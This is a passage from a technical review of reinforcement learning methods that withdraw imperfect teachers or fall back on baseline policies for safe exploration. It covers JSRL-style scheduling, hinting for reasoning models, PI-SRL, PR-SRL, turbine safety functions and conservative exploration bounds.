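The 34 tasks were the 25 control tasks and nine grid mazes. Most teachers in the control tasks were partly trained policies, which scored between 26% and 97% of the best final return that any method reached and averaged 60%. In the mazes, the teacher was a planner with added errors, and it averaged 73% of the maximum. Speed in the table below is the number of steps before the learner first reached 75% of the best final return.

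| Method | Median steps to reach 75% | Average final return (best method on each task = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned share | 5.1 million | 0.96 |
| JSRL | 5.8 million | 0.89 |
| Imitation first, then PPO | 6.0 million | 0.83 |
| Linear schedule over 2.5 million steps | 6.6 million | 0.85 |
| PPO alone | 11.9 million | 0.67 |

JSRL is close in speed, and it may have been at a disadvantage because Affinita and colleagues had to adapt it to PPO.

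The learner ended with a lower score than PPO alone on seven of the 25 control tasks, contrary to the paper's claim that it ends up at least as good. Three of these gaps were 1% or less. The largest was in swinging up a pole on a cart, where the learner scored 661 and PPO alone scored 754. In an easy reaching task, the learner scored 899 to PPO's 955 and was also slower to reach the 75% mark.

Bad teachers can't explain these two results. The teachers scored 693 and 927, over 90% of the best return in both tasks, and the learners ended below them. With five runs per task, some of this could be chance. Guidance may also help little where PPO already learns quickly, so even a small disturbance shows up as worse performance.

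Another experiment tested whether the method withdraws weak teachers sooner. The teacher was a planner that controlled a pole on a cart using a model of the physics. Affinita and colleagues made the masses in the model increasingly wrong. With the correct masses, λ reached zero after 9.8 million steps. With masses 90% too low, it reached zero after 2.2 million, and the learner still performed better at the end than PPO alone.

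Even a teacher that always fails can be useful. In a large, slippery version of Frozen Lake, the teacher followed the shortest route, which passed so close to the holes that the teacher never reached the goal. PPO alone never reached the goal either. The learner with a learned share kept the general route but moved away from the holes, and it succeeded in 98.5% of its final test episodes, compared with 28% for JSRL.

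### Withdrawing when the learner improves or becomes confident

Giving the teacher whole blocks takes a long time if the teacher is a large model that answers slowly. Two methods from 2026 query such teachers sparingly, at times chosen based only on information about the learner.

In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026), Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with help from a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. This teacher succeeded about 40% of the time. It gave advice on at most 20% of steps and never controlled the arm directly. An extra training term encouraged the learner to move in the direction the teacher suggested, but the learner chose how far to move. The program used less advice as rewards improved, and stopped using it permanently after a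 steady improvement past a set level.

After a fixed number of steps for each task, guided learners succeeded 78% of the time on average, compared with 34% for PPO alone. They were slightly behind on two of the nine task versions, with wide margins of error. Returns dipped temporarily after the teacher's guidance ended, but the success rate held or improved.

A version that also copied the size of the teacher's movements did much worse. In one peg-lifting task, it succeeded 0.8% of the time at the fixed number of steps, while PPO alone succeeded 85% of the time. Both teacher-guided versions used the same rule for withdrawing the teacher, so a good rule can't make up for following the teacher too closely before it is withdrawn.

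SAGE (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026, *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*) uses a vision-language model to guide the learner when it is unsure. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the learner spreads its choices evenly over the actions and low when it strongly prefers one. When entropy is above a threshold, the vision-language model selects an action based on the scene, and the learner carries out that action and later imitates it. In six of the seven test environments, the model was used on only 1.2% to 13.3% of steps.

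The drawback is that a learner can be confident and wrong. With four actions, a learner that gives one a 97% probability has about 12% of the maximum entropy, whether or not that action is right. If it has copied a mistake from the teacher, it stops querying the teacher and keeps the mistake. Bonetta and colleagues tried to prevent this by imitating an action more strongly when it seemed to lead to reward, but they found no consistent benefit.

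After 100,000 steps, SAGE had solved a card-matching task on which both its teacher and PPO scored almost nothing. But in a room with a gap in a wall of lava, SAGE scored 0.688, while PPO alone scored 0.945. SAGE's score in that room fell to zero when its teacher suggested random actions. Bonetta and colleagues say that SAGE isn't designed to withstand misleading teachers. Their longer tests, of 5 million steps, used only a nearly perfect rule-based teacher, so it is unknown whether SAGE would have recovered from the worse teachers with more training.

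*A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2025) tested fixed schedules in a simulated computer network under attack. The teacher was a policy trained for 100 episodes. The most successful approach trained the learner to predict the teacher's choices, and reduced the weight of this training over the first few intervals. The learner reached the teacher's level by about episode 20, while PPO alone took until about episode 110. PPO alone caught up with the guided learner by about episode 180. Including the teacher's 100 episodes, the guided learner needed about 120 episodes to reach the teacher's level, so using a teacher did not reduce the total amount of training.

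Another approach in the same study blocked every action that the teacher did not recommend. Rewards started at about 50 and fell to about 40 as the program gradually lifted the block, and lifting it abruptly also caused a marked drop. This may be because the learner had little practice in rejecting bad actions while its choices were restricted.

| Study | Early performance | Final performance |
|---|---|---|
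| Moroncelli and colleagues | 78% success after a fixed number of steps, against 34% for PPO alone | Not given separately; averaged over all of training, success was 78% against 62% |
| Bonetta and colleagues | Better than PPO in five of seven environments, equal in one and worse in one | With a rule-based teacher, better in five of six environments and equal in one |
| Tholl and colleagues | Reached the teacher's level by episode 20, against 110 for PPO alone | No lasting advantage after about episode 180 |

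Early gains are therefore much better established than final ones, at least for imperfect teachers. Rising rewards and growing confidence are weak evidence of the teacher's quality. A misleading teacher that keeps rewards low would continue to give advice under the first rule, which waits for rewards to rise. Under the second, which waits for confidence to grow, a teacher whose errors the learner has copied would leave after the harm was done.

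### Hints for language models

The same trade-off arises when language models learn to reason. Developers often train them with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, there is nothing to reinforce, so a hint can help.

Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with hints written by GPT-4o, then tested it without hints on seven benchmarks.

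| When the model received a hint during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 49.3 |
| When all its attempts had failed | 51.0 |
| When fewer than a quarter had succeeded | 50.5 |
| Always | 41.0 |

With constant hints, the model scored about 8 points lower than with no hints, and only 2.5 points higher than before training. Hints given only after complete failure need no separate schedule, because they stop once the model can solve the problem. At first, the model that received these hints still solved fewer problems unaided than the one trained without hints, but it later did better. The final gain was small, and when Nath and colleagues allowed longer answers, it shrank to 0.3 points for this model, though a larger model gained 3.4.

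Reducing the teacher's influence gradually can also work. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger model to provide the next word fragment it would choose at each point in the learner's own answer. The weight of this guidance falls to zero by step 200. With a constant weight, the learner's rewards levelled off early. Fading the guidance until training ended, at about step 300, also gave worse results than ending it at step 200. A starting weight ten times higher held rewards down from the beginning, even with the guidance ending at step 200.

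On maths tests, the learner scored 45.6 with fading guidance, 44.1 with constant guidance and 43.4 with none, so most of the gain depended on gradually withdrawing the teacher. The corresponding scores on other subjects were 56.8, 56.0 and 52.1, so most of the gain there came from having a teacher.

A teacher can guide a coding agent, which edits files and calls tools over many turns, on just the turns it gets wrong. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Frans, Rush and colleagues (2026) insert a written correction just before such a turn. The same model, reading that correction, then acts as the teacher for the turn. This taught an agent a new search-tool format that it had never used correctly, without reducing its success at coding. Because only wrong turns received guidance, the guidance faded out as the errors disappeared.

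In a harder test, the agent had to include a status report in the form of a poem in every turn. It never learned to do this from reward alone, but it did learn from corrections on the turns where it failed, with little loss in coding. When Frans and colleagues corrected every turn, including those the agent had got right, the agent solved fewer coding problems. In a separate test with several style rules, weighting the corrections too heavily sped up progress at first, but the output then became longer and more random, and eventually both style and coding collapsed.

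### Failures while the teacher or the learner is acting

Withdrawing a robot's bad teacher limits how long the teacher can do harm, but doesn't prevent a failure while it is in control. In the experiment with the wrong masses, the worst teacher kept a share of control for 2.2 million steps. If that share fell evenly from 0.5, the teacher chose the action in about 550,000 of those steps. A teacher also keeps control until the end of each block, even if it is heading for a hole. Affinita and colleagues scored the learner acting alone and did not count failures during training.

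The learner can cause failures too. In the rocket experiment, an untrained learner could take over while the rocket was falling fast and close to the ground, which is acceptable only in a simulator. The vision-language-action teacher never moves the robot arm, so it can't crash the arm directly, but the learner's exploration can. Once the teacher has been removed, it can't intervene, unlike a baseline policy kept as a fallback.

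Withdrawing the teacher may even increase crashes, because these rules are based on reward, success or confidence. Suppose a teacher earns a reward of 5 per block and crashes once in 1,000 blocks, while the learner earns 7 and crashes once in 50. If each crash carries a penalty of 50, the teacher averages 4.95 per block and the learner averages 6. Under a rule that compares returns, the learner would get full control, and the robot would crash 20 times as often.

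## Handing control to a baseline policy in unfamiliar states

A program that keeps a baseline policy as a fallback needs a rule for when to hand over control. García and Fernández's algorithm PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning) first imitates a safe but suboptimal baseline. Later, it hands control to the baseline whenever the learner reaches a state unlike any it has stored.

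### Copying the baseline into cases

PI-SRL keeps a memory of cases. Each case consists of a state, an action to take there and an estimate of the return that follows. To choose an action, the learner looks for the stored state c nearest to the current state s, using the ordinary straight-line distance:

d(s, c) = √[ (s₁ − c₁)² + (s₂ − c₂)² + … ]

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the numbers that describe a state, such as positions and speeds. The current state counts as known if the nearest stored state is within a threshold θ, and as unknown otherwise.

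Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall, and its state consists of its distance from the wall in metres and its speed in metres per second. Its memory holds three states, (2.0, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1), and θ is 0.3.

| Current state | Nearest stored state | Distance between them | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.8, 0.6) | (2.0, 0.5) | 0.22 | Learner |
| (1.5, 0.9) | (2.0, 0.5) | 0.64 | Baseline |
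| (0.1, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.28 | Learner |
| (5.0, 0.0) | (2.0, 0.5) | 3.04 | Baseline |

Whether a state counts as known depends on the units. If the designer measured the distance from the wall in centimetres and raised θ to 30, a robot 2 metres from the wall would be in a known state at almost any speed.

The memory starts empty, so at first the baseline chooses every action. Each time the baseline acts in an unknown state, the program stores the state and action as a new case. In known states, the learner repeats the stored action. When the memory is full, the program deletes the cases it has used least. In a car-parking task, the learner was taking nearly every action from stored cases after 40 to 50 trials, and the car had not hit anything.

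Recording everything the baseline does can work much worse than calling it only in unfamiliar states. García and Fernández recorded 100 episodes of a simulated helicopter, which gave 600,000 cases, and the policy copied from them still crashed continually. In their explanation, each stored action is slightly wrong for the current state, and these errors add up until the helicopter is far from any stored state, where the nearest stored action may be badly wrong. PI-SRL, which needed fewer than 50,000 cases, calls the baseline at that point and stores its response, so it learns how to recover.

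| Task | Baseline's average score | Copy made with the distance test | Copy made by recording everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 9,292 | 9,230 | 8,055, with failures in most trials |
| Hovering a helicopter | −78,036 | −85,130 | Crashed consistently |
| Running a company (million euros) | 5.24 | 4.02 | 3.98 |

The distance test made little difference in the business task. The copy there also earned 23% less than the baseline, so the learner began the next stage at a disadvantage.

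### Small changes around the stored actions

The copy can't outperform the baseline, so in the second stage PI-SRL varies its actions. The program first runs the copy for a number of episodes to estimate the return from each stored state. Each later episode then works as follows:

- In a known state, the learner takes the stored action plus a small random amount, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ.
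- In an unknown state, the baseline acts until the learner is back in a known state.
- After the episode, the program compares the total reward with that of the best episode so far, and discards the episode if it falls short by more than 5%.
- If the episode was good enough, the program adds the unknown states and the baseline's actions to the memory. It also replaces a stored action if the varied one did better than expected.

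"Better than expected" means that the advantage, measured here over a single step, is positive:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose V(s) is 5, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. If V(s′) is 6, then δ is 1.4 and the new action replaces the old one. If V(s′) is only 4, then δ is −0.4 and the old action stays.

Discarding bad episodes keeps a crash from spoiling the stored policy. But the memory then has no record of where the crash happened, so the same random change can cause another one.

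The designer sets θ to the average distance between successive states while the baseline is in control. García and Fernández suggest starting the noise level σ at 0.0000009 and raising it until the policy is good or damage is high. On a real machine, finding the limit of safe noise this way would involve exceeding it.

The method assumes that nearby states have similar best actions and that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. Both assumptions fail at the edge of a staircase, where a few centimetres separate a harmless step from a fall.

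### More reward, more failures

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks and compared it with two other methods. One was an evolutionary method that had won the helicopter event of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition. It starts with neural networks that imitate safe controllers, changes them slightly at random and keeps the best. The other, a risk-sensitive method by Geibel and Wysotzki, learns the probability of ending in failure and weighs it against expected return.

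In the car-parking task, the learner steers a car around an obstacle into a garage. It earns up to 10 points for parking well, and loses 1 point and ends the trial if it hits a wall or the obstacle. The figures cover 500 trials and are averaged over ten runs. With σ at 0.0009, the car never hit anything, but it parked only slightly better than the copy. With σ at 0.09, the learner collected the highest total reward, about 3,053 points, or 6.1 per trial compared with the baseline's 4.75. It also crashed 78.8 times, in about 16% of trials. With σ at 0.9, collisions increased greatly and the reward fell.

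The stored cases show that the learner improved by shortening the baseline's route, which went the long way around the obstacle. The learner first passed closer to the obstacle, then found a shorter route on the other side and eventually deleted the old one. Better parking therefore required driving nearer to things the car could hit. The evolutionary method reached a similar final performance but improved more slowly and had more collisions. The risk-sensitive method crashed consistently when its weights favoured reward.

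In pole balancing, the task became safer as the policy improved. The reward was highest with the pole upright and the cart in the middle of the track, far from any failure, so the stored states gradually moved away from danger. In the runs with the most useful noise level, 126 failures occurred in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the next 8,000, so the failure rate roughly halved. PI-SRL had fewer failures and a higher reward than the evolutionary method. As in car parking, ten times as much noise led to more failures and less reward.

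In the helicopter task, the learner must hover near a fixed point in changing wind. Twelve numbers describe the state and four describe the action, and an episode lasts 6,000 steps unless the helicopter crashes. The averages below cover all 5,000 training episodes.

| Policy or method | Average reward per episode | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | −78,036 | None |
| PI-SRL, σ = 0.0009 | −36,020 | None |
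| PI-SRL, σ = 0.009 | −15,140 | Some |
| Evolutionary method | −14,260 | Many more than PI-SRL |

The evolutionary method earned slightly more reward than PI-SRL but crashed far more often, mostly early in training, while PI-SRL's crashes came later. The risk-sensitive method crashed more often than PI-SRL and earned less at every setting. It took about 3,000 episodes to learn which states were risky, because it had to crash to find out. García and Fernández call PI-SRL's performance at the lower noise level weak, but it more than halved the baseline's losses without crashing, which may be the most useful result in the table for someone with only one helicopter.

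In the business task, the learner runs a simulated company against five competitors, setting ten quantities, such as prices and advertising, in each of 52 rounds. The company goes bankrupt if its losses exceed 10% of its net assets. It never went bankrupt with σ at 9 or below. It earned the most with σ at 90, which caused a few bankruptcies, and less with σ at 900, which caused more. The evolutionary method had the most bankruptcies. The risk-sensitive method had too few bankruptcies to learn what caused them.

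García and Fernández conclude that PI-SRL had the best reward and the fewest failures in every task except the helicopter. This is fair as a comparison with the other methods, but PI-SRL earned its highest rewards at noise settings that caused failures, and its failure-free runs earned less.

### Collisions without deliberate exploration

Setting σ = 0 stops the learner from adding random changes of its own, but does not make it safe. The car-parking simulator always disturbs the steering slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.1. García and Fernández made the copy under these conditions, then raised the disturbance to 0.3 and set σ to 0. The stored policy, which had never crashed before, now collided repeatedly. With even stronger disturbances, the car crashed in every episode.

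The stronger disturbance pushed the car out of the states it had stored. The baseline took over there, as intended, but did not prevent the collisions. The car may already have been too close to the wall, or the baseline may have been unable to cope with such unreliable steering. In either case, the copy avoided collisions only in the conditions in which the baseline had demonstrated the task. Worn brakes or a stronger wind could have the same effect on a real machine.

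Performance also improved slightly in this test, because the baseline's actions in new states sometimes led to better routes, which the program stored. But because the learner added no noise of its own, it could not find actions better than the baseline's.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

The last two rows of the robot-and-wall table show how the distance test can fail. When the robot is standing still 5 metres from the wall, it is in no danger, but the program calls the baseline because it has stored no similar state. When the robot is 0.1 metres from the wall and moving at 0.3 metres per second, it will hit the wall in a third of a second, but the program treats this state as known because it resembles one in which the robot was creeping forward safely.

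Unnecessary calls to the baseline only reduce learning somewhat, whereas missed dangers cause crashes. Random changes to the learner's actions make crashes more likely. García and Fernández acknowledge that if known states border directly on failures, the learner will often enter a failure state while exploring. They suggest adding a way to detect known states that can lead directly to failure.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that a distance test can work if safety changes gradually from state to state. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe when taking action a in state s, and let m(s) be the action a mentor would take there. They assume that

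| μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′)) | ≤ L · d(s, s′)

Using the mentor's advice for a nearby state s′ therefore adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two states. If L is 0.1 and the states are 0.2 apart, the added risk is at most 2 percentage points.

The robot near the wall shows how small the threshold can need to be. Suppose the mentor would brake at (0.1, 0.3) and certainly stop in time, while copying the gentle forward motion stored for (0.3, 0.1) would certainly cause a crash. Copying an action from a state 0.28 away then raises the crash probability from 0 to 1, so L must be at least 3.5. To keep the added risk below 1%, the threshold would have to be about 0.003, a hundred times smaller than the 0.3 in the example.

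Plaut and colleagues' algorithm is also stricter than PI-SRL. It asks the mentor for help unless the mentor has already chosen the same action in a nearby state. Under further standard assumptions, the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero, even if some mistakes are irreversible. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, who may be far from optimal. PI-SRL tries actions that its baseline never took, which is why it can outperform the baseline and also why it lacks such a guarantee.

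The number of requests can remain high for a long time. With n numbers describing the state, the bound on requests over T steps grows in proportion to

T^((2n + 1) / (2n + 2))

Ignoring constant factors, a learner whose state is described by two numbers would ask its mentor for help on about 10% of the first million steps. With twelve numbers, as in the helicopter task, it would ask on about 59%. Plaut and colleagues also cite a proof that without an assumption like theirs, no learner can reliably avoid catastrophe, even with a mentor.

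Researchers have looked for signals that track danger more closely than novelty does. *Safe reinforcement learning using risk mapping by similarity* (2019) describes a method that estimates a new state's risk from its similarity to known risky states. This targets danger directly, but it requires an initial set of states already identified as risky.

Some recent robot methods monitor the learner's own behaviour as well as, or instead of, its surroundings. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) looks for both several unfamiliar observations in a row and high uncertainty about which action to take, so a single odd camera image is not enough to predict a failure. The method needs only a few successful runs for calibration and no examples of failure.

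In *EqC*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) use a robot policy that starts each action as random noise and improves it in steps. Over these steps, a learned score should rise in the pattern seen in expert demonstrations. If the score departs from this pattern several times in a row, an expert takes over, and the robot later trains on the expert's recovery. This check measures whether the policy is producing its action normally, so it can trigger a takeover in a familiar scene or fail to trigger one in an unfamiliar scene.

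No signal for when to hand over control has proved best in general. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, including novelty detection, in 19 simulated environments. The learners had mastered their training tasks and then faced changed ones. None of the methods consistently beat the others, and all fell well short of a rule trained with access to the expert and the test tasks.

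### Calling the baseline sooner

The distance test can also hand control to the baseline too late. García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a helicopter that is already about to crash when it reaches an unknown state, so no action the baseline takes can save it. PI-SRL's rule makes this more likely because it gives the baseline no control until the distance passes θ.

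Their newer method, PR-SRL (Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning), replaces the sharp threshold with a probability that rises with distance. At each step, the baseline acts with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = k(d/θ − 1) + 1

Here d is the distance to the nearest stored state and k sets how steeply the curve rises. The "+ 1" shifts the curve towards shorter distances, so the agent calls on the baseline earlier. The paper prints the equation with the opposite sign for this shift, but its text and results describe a shift towards shorter distances.

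| Distance to the nearest case | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 0.7% | Under 0.01% |
| Half of θ | 62% | 38% | 12% | 0.7% |
| θ | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1.5 times θ | 82% | 92% | 98% | 99.9% |

When k is 1, the baseline chooses at least half of all actions, even in states identical to stored ones, so the learner has little room to improve. When k is 12, the rule is close to PI-SRL's.

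The idea comes from policy reuse, in which a learner follows an old policy with some probability and its own policy otherwise. In PR-SRL, this probability falls in states where the learner has gathered cases and rises again if the learner leaves those states. The method is therefore a form of annealing that depends on the state rather than on time.

PR-SRL also skips the copying stage. It starts with an empty memory, so at first every state is unknown and the baseline is in control. To test whether skipping this stage mattered, García and Fernández ran PI-SRL without it. Its reward started lower but reached a similar level, with a similar number of failures.

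The drawback of a gradual rule is that the learner sometimes acts in unknown states, which PI-SRL never allows. With k at 12 and no shift, this happened on about 122 of the 6,000 steps in each helicopter episode. Adding the shift reduced this to 47 steps but increased the steps on which the baseline acted in known states from 483 to 739.

With k at 1, 3 or 6, the shifted rule removed the failures in both of García and Fernández's tasks. The helicopter never crashed in ten runs of 5,000 episodes each, and the company never went bankrupt in ten runs of 100 episodes each. With k at 6, the learner also earned about as much as PI-SRL. Failures returned when k was 12. Without the shift, the helicopter still crashed at k = 6, though less often than with PI-SRL.

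Fifty thousand episodes without a crash is strong evidence that crashes are rare in this simulator with this baseline. The evidence from the business task is weaker, because even if one episode in 500 led to bankruptcy, there would be about a 14% chance of seeing no bankruptcies in 1,000 episodes.

It is less clear whether the gradual rise itself made the difference, because a smaller θ would also make PI-SRL call the baseline sooner, and García and Fernández did not compare PR-SRL with that simpler change. They also took the helicopter's noise level from earlier PI-SRL experiments in which the helicopter had crashed. A designer with a real helicopter would have to find both σ and k without that information. García and Fernández recommend starting with small values of both and increasing them only until the policy is good enough, to avoid testing riskier settings unnecessarily.

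### Checking whether a rescue is still possible

An earlier paper, *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008), deals with late rescues by looking ahead. It defines a step as fatal if its reward falls below a set limit, and a state as supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal step from there. In a critical state, the learner can still escape, but some action would be fatal or lead to a supercritical state. A robot approaching a wall is in a critical state while it can still brake in time, and in a supercritical state after that.

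Their test problem is a simplified gas turbine. Burning more fuel produces more power, but it can also cause humming that damages the turbine. The fuel level f lies between 0 and 1, and the learner can raise it, lower it by 0.05 or leave it alone. The humming h then changes to

h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5)

and the reward is

4f′² − [ (h′ − f′/5) / 5 ]²

where f′ is the new fuel level. A reward below −1 is fatal.

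Suppose the turbine has just reached a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming level of 4. The reward for that step is 2.66, more than twice the average reward of the best policy, but the learner can no longer save the turbine. If it cuts the fuel at once, the humming rises to 6.8 and the reward is still 1.13. If it cuts the fuel again, the humming rises to 10.9 and the reward drops to −2.04. The other actions do no better. A rule triggered by a fall in the reward would therefore act too late.

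Hans and colleagues avoid such states with a safety function. Before the learner tries an action, the function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the learner took it and then handed control to a backup policy. If the estimate is below the limit, the learner does not take the action. The function is trained on data the learner has already collected, so its protection depends on how well it predicts the results of untried actions. Later methods that predict harm during training use a similar idea.

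The backup policy can be an existing controller. If there is none, the program can learn one by maximising the worst reward still to come instead of the total:

Q_min(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ r, max Q_min(s′, a′) ]

The outer minimum is over every possible next state s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Suppose one route gives rewards of 5, −3 and 5, and another gives 1, 1 and 1. Ordinary Q-learning without discounting chooses the first route because its total is 7 instead of 3. The backup policy chooses the second because its worst reward is 1 instead of −3.

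The learner also explores in levels. The starting state has level 0, and each state the learner discovers by trying a new action is one level above the state it came from. The learner tries all the apparently safe actions at one level before moving on to the next, so it doesn't rush into distant states it knows little about.

Hans and colleagues tested the method with two backup policies. One was a simple controller that raised the fuel level if it was at 0.4 or below and lowered it otherwise. The other was learned from a short demonstration of 324 steps. The learner never took a fatal step in either experiment, and the data it collected were enough to find the best policy, with an average reward of 1.166.

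This is a small problem, with two numbers for the state and no randomness. Hans and colleagues leave open how to handle states with many more dimensions and how to estimate the safety function's errors. Both matter for a real turbine, where one wrong prediction could cause the damage the method is meant to prevent.

### Poor starting policies and poor baselines

The learned backup policy in the turbine experiments was less safe than the simple controller. The safety function took the backup's limits into account, so it rejected some actions unnecessarily early and the learner explored a smaller area. PI-SRL has no such check, so a poor policy can cause more crashes.

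García and Fernández tested this in the helicopter task by starting PI-SRL's second stage with different sets of stored cases, keeping the noise level at 0.009.

| Starting policy | Average reward per episode before training | Crashes before training | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal | −13,940 | None | Slight improvement |
| Safe copy of the baseline | −85,130 | None | Near-optimal |
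| Poor | −91,724 | Occasional | Near-optimal, but with more crashes |
| Very poor | −108,548 | In nearly every episode | Some improvement, with many crashes |

The poor policy scored only 8% worse than the safe copy, even though the poor policy crashed and the safe copy did not. Average reward alone would therefore be a bad way to choose a starting policy.

With the very poor start, the learner settled in a local optimum, a policy that no small change could improve. García and Fernández think the starting policy probably caused this. The 5% rule may have contributed, because if nearly every early episode ends in a crash, the best episode so far may be bad too, and the program will accept others like it. With a near-optimal start, the same rule protects the policy by rejecting every episode that scores below about −14,637.

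In both poor cases, crashes were most common early on and declined as the stored states moved away from danger.

The 2012 paper describes changes only to the stored cases, not to the baseline policy that PI-SRL calls in unknown states. The learner probably still had a safe controller to fall back on, so the test shows the effect of poor initial cases rather than a poor baseline.

García and Fernández filled this gap in 2019 by using a poor policy and a very poor policy as the baseline itself. PI-SRL and PR-SRL still learned near-optimal behaviour with the poor baseline, but both performed much worse with the very poor one. PR-SRL could then no longer avoid crashes, even with k at 6, though it had far fewer than PI-SRL and fewer than either baseline acting alone.

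PR-SRL's crash-free record therefore depended on a baseline that did not crash. Because PR-SRL starts with an empty memory, the same baseline supplies the actions the learner copies and takes control in unfamiliar states. The test does not show whether a bad baseline does more harm by supplying bad actions to copy or by failing to prevent crashes when it takes control.

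## Limiting losses relative to a baseline policy

PR-SRL switches to its baseline policy in unfamiliar states, but it does not limit how much reward the learner may lose during training. Conservative exploration imposes such a limit by requiring the learner's total expected reward to stay above a set fraction of what the baseline policy would have earned over the same period. This suits organisations that already have a working system, such as a shop with a rule for reordering stock, and want to look for a better one without a costly drop in performance.

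Yifan Wu and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 for bandit problems, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among several actions and its choices don't affect the situations it meets later. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extended it to tasks in which the learner's choices do affect later situations.

### A budget for exploration

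For tasks with episodes of fixed length, Garcelon and colleagues require that after every episode k,

V(π₁) + V(π₂) + … + V(πₖ) ≥ (1 − α) · k · V_b

V(πᵢ) is the expected total reward of the policy used in episode i, V_b is the baseline's expected reward per episode, and α is the fraction the designer is willing to lose.

Suppose the baseline earns 10 per episode, α is 10%, and an exploratory episode may earn 0. The condition requires an average of 9 per episode, so each baseline episode adds a surplus of 1, and the exploratory episode could fall 9 short. Nine baseline episodes must therefore come first. If the exploratory episode then earns 0, the total after ten episodes is 90, which is 90% of what the baseline would have earned.

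The wait depends on the allowed loss and on the least that the exploratory episode can be expected to earn:

| Least expected reward of the exploratory episode | Baseline episodes needed first (10% loss allowed) | 5% loss allowed | 1% loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 | 39 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

A new policy that reliably earns 12 adds 3 to the savings in every episode, so a learner that improves on the baseline will soon have plenty of room to explore.

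Recent work on bandits varies the form of the budget. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) lets the designer grant a reserve at the start. With a reserve of 9, the learner in the example could explore in its first episode. A fixed fraction also lets the total loss grow steadily, to 1,000 points after 1,000 episodes in the example. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) limits the total expected loss relative to the baseline so that it grows only logarithmically with time.

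### Optimism to choose a policy, pessimism to check it

The learner doesn't know the true value of a policy it hasn't tried, so it has to estimate it from recorded steps. An ordinary estimate is often too high, and a learner that picks the policy with the best estimate tends to pick one it overrates. Garcelon and colleagues therefore check the condition with a lower bound that is very likely to be below the true value:

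v(s) = r̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here a is the action the policy takes in state s, r̂ is the average reward recorded for that action, and p̂ is how often each next state s′ followed it. The penalty b is large for actions the learner has rarely tried. The program starts at the last step of the episode and works backwards.

The learner chooses which policy to try by adding the penalty to the estimated reward instead of subtracting it, much like the bonus that Jin and colleagues use. Suppose a two-step policy has estimated rewards of 5 and 6, with penalties of 4 and 1. Its optimistic value is 16, which makes it attractive, but its pessimistic value is only 6. If a 10% loss is allowed, the learner must run the baseline for three episodes before trying this policy.

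The condition applies to the learner's expected rewards, not the rewards it actually receives, so a learner can satisfy it and still have a run of poor episodes. Garcelon and colleagues considered using actual rewards, but even the best policy could then break the condition through bad luck.

### The algorithm and the cost of caution

Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm for episodes, CUCB-VI, works as follows:

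1. The program finds the policy with the highest optimistic value and calculates its pessimistic value.
2. It adds this to the pessimistic values of all earlier exploratory episodes and to the baseline's known value for each episode in which the baseline acted.
3. If the total is at least (1 − α) · k · V_b, the learner runs the new policy for the whole episode. Otherwise the baseline runs.

With high probability, the condition then holds throughout training. The price is extra regret, because the baseline earns less than the best policy whenever it takes over. Let g be the gap between the best policy and the baseline, and let m = αV_b be the loss allowed per episode. The extra regret is at most g times the number of fallback episodes, which is at most proportional to

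H⁵ · S² · A · (log K)² / [ m (g + m) ]

for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and K episodes. Ordinary regret grows roughly with √K, so the cost of caution becomes a negligible share of the total in a long enough run. A stricter limit raises it. If g is 2, reducing m from 0.5 to 0.25 multiplies the bound by 2.2.

The constants in the bound are too large for it to usefully predict the number of fallback episodes. For a grid of 12 squares with four moves and ten steps per episode, the full formula allows over a billion fallback episodes, while Garcelon and colleagues' experiment on such a grid lasted about 3,000 episodes.

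Loose lower bounds also slow the learner down in practice. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) reports a bandit simulation in which one learner could check the condition exactly. Its regret was almost the same as that of an unconstrained learner, while a learner that relied on lower bounds had much higher regret. Uncertainty about whether the condition held therefore caused most of the extra regret in that test.

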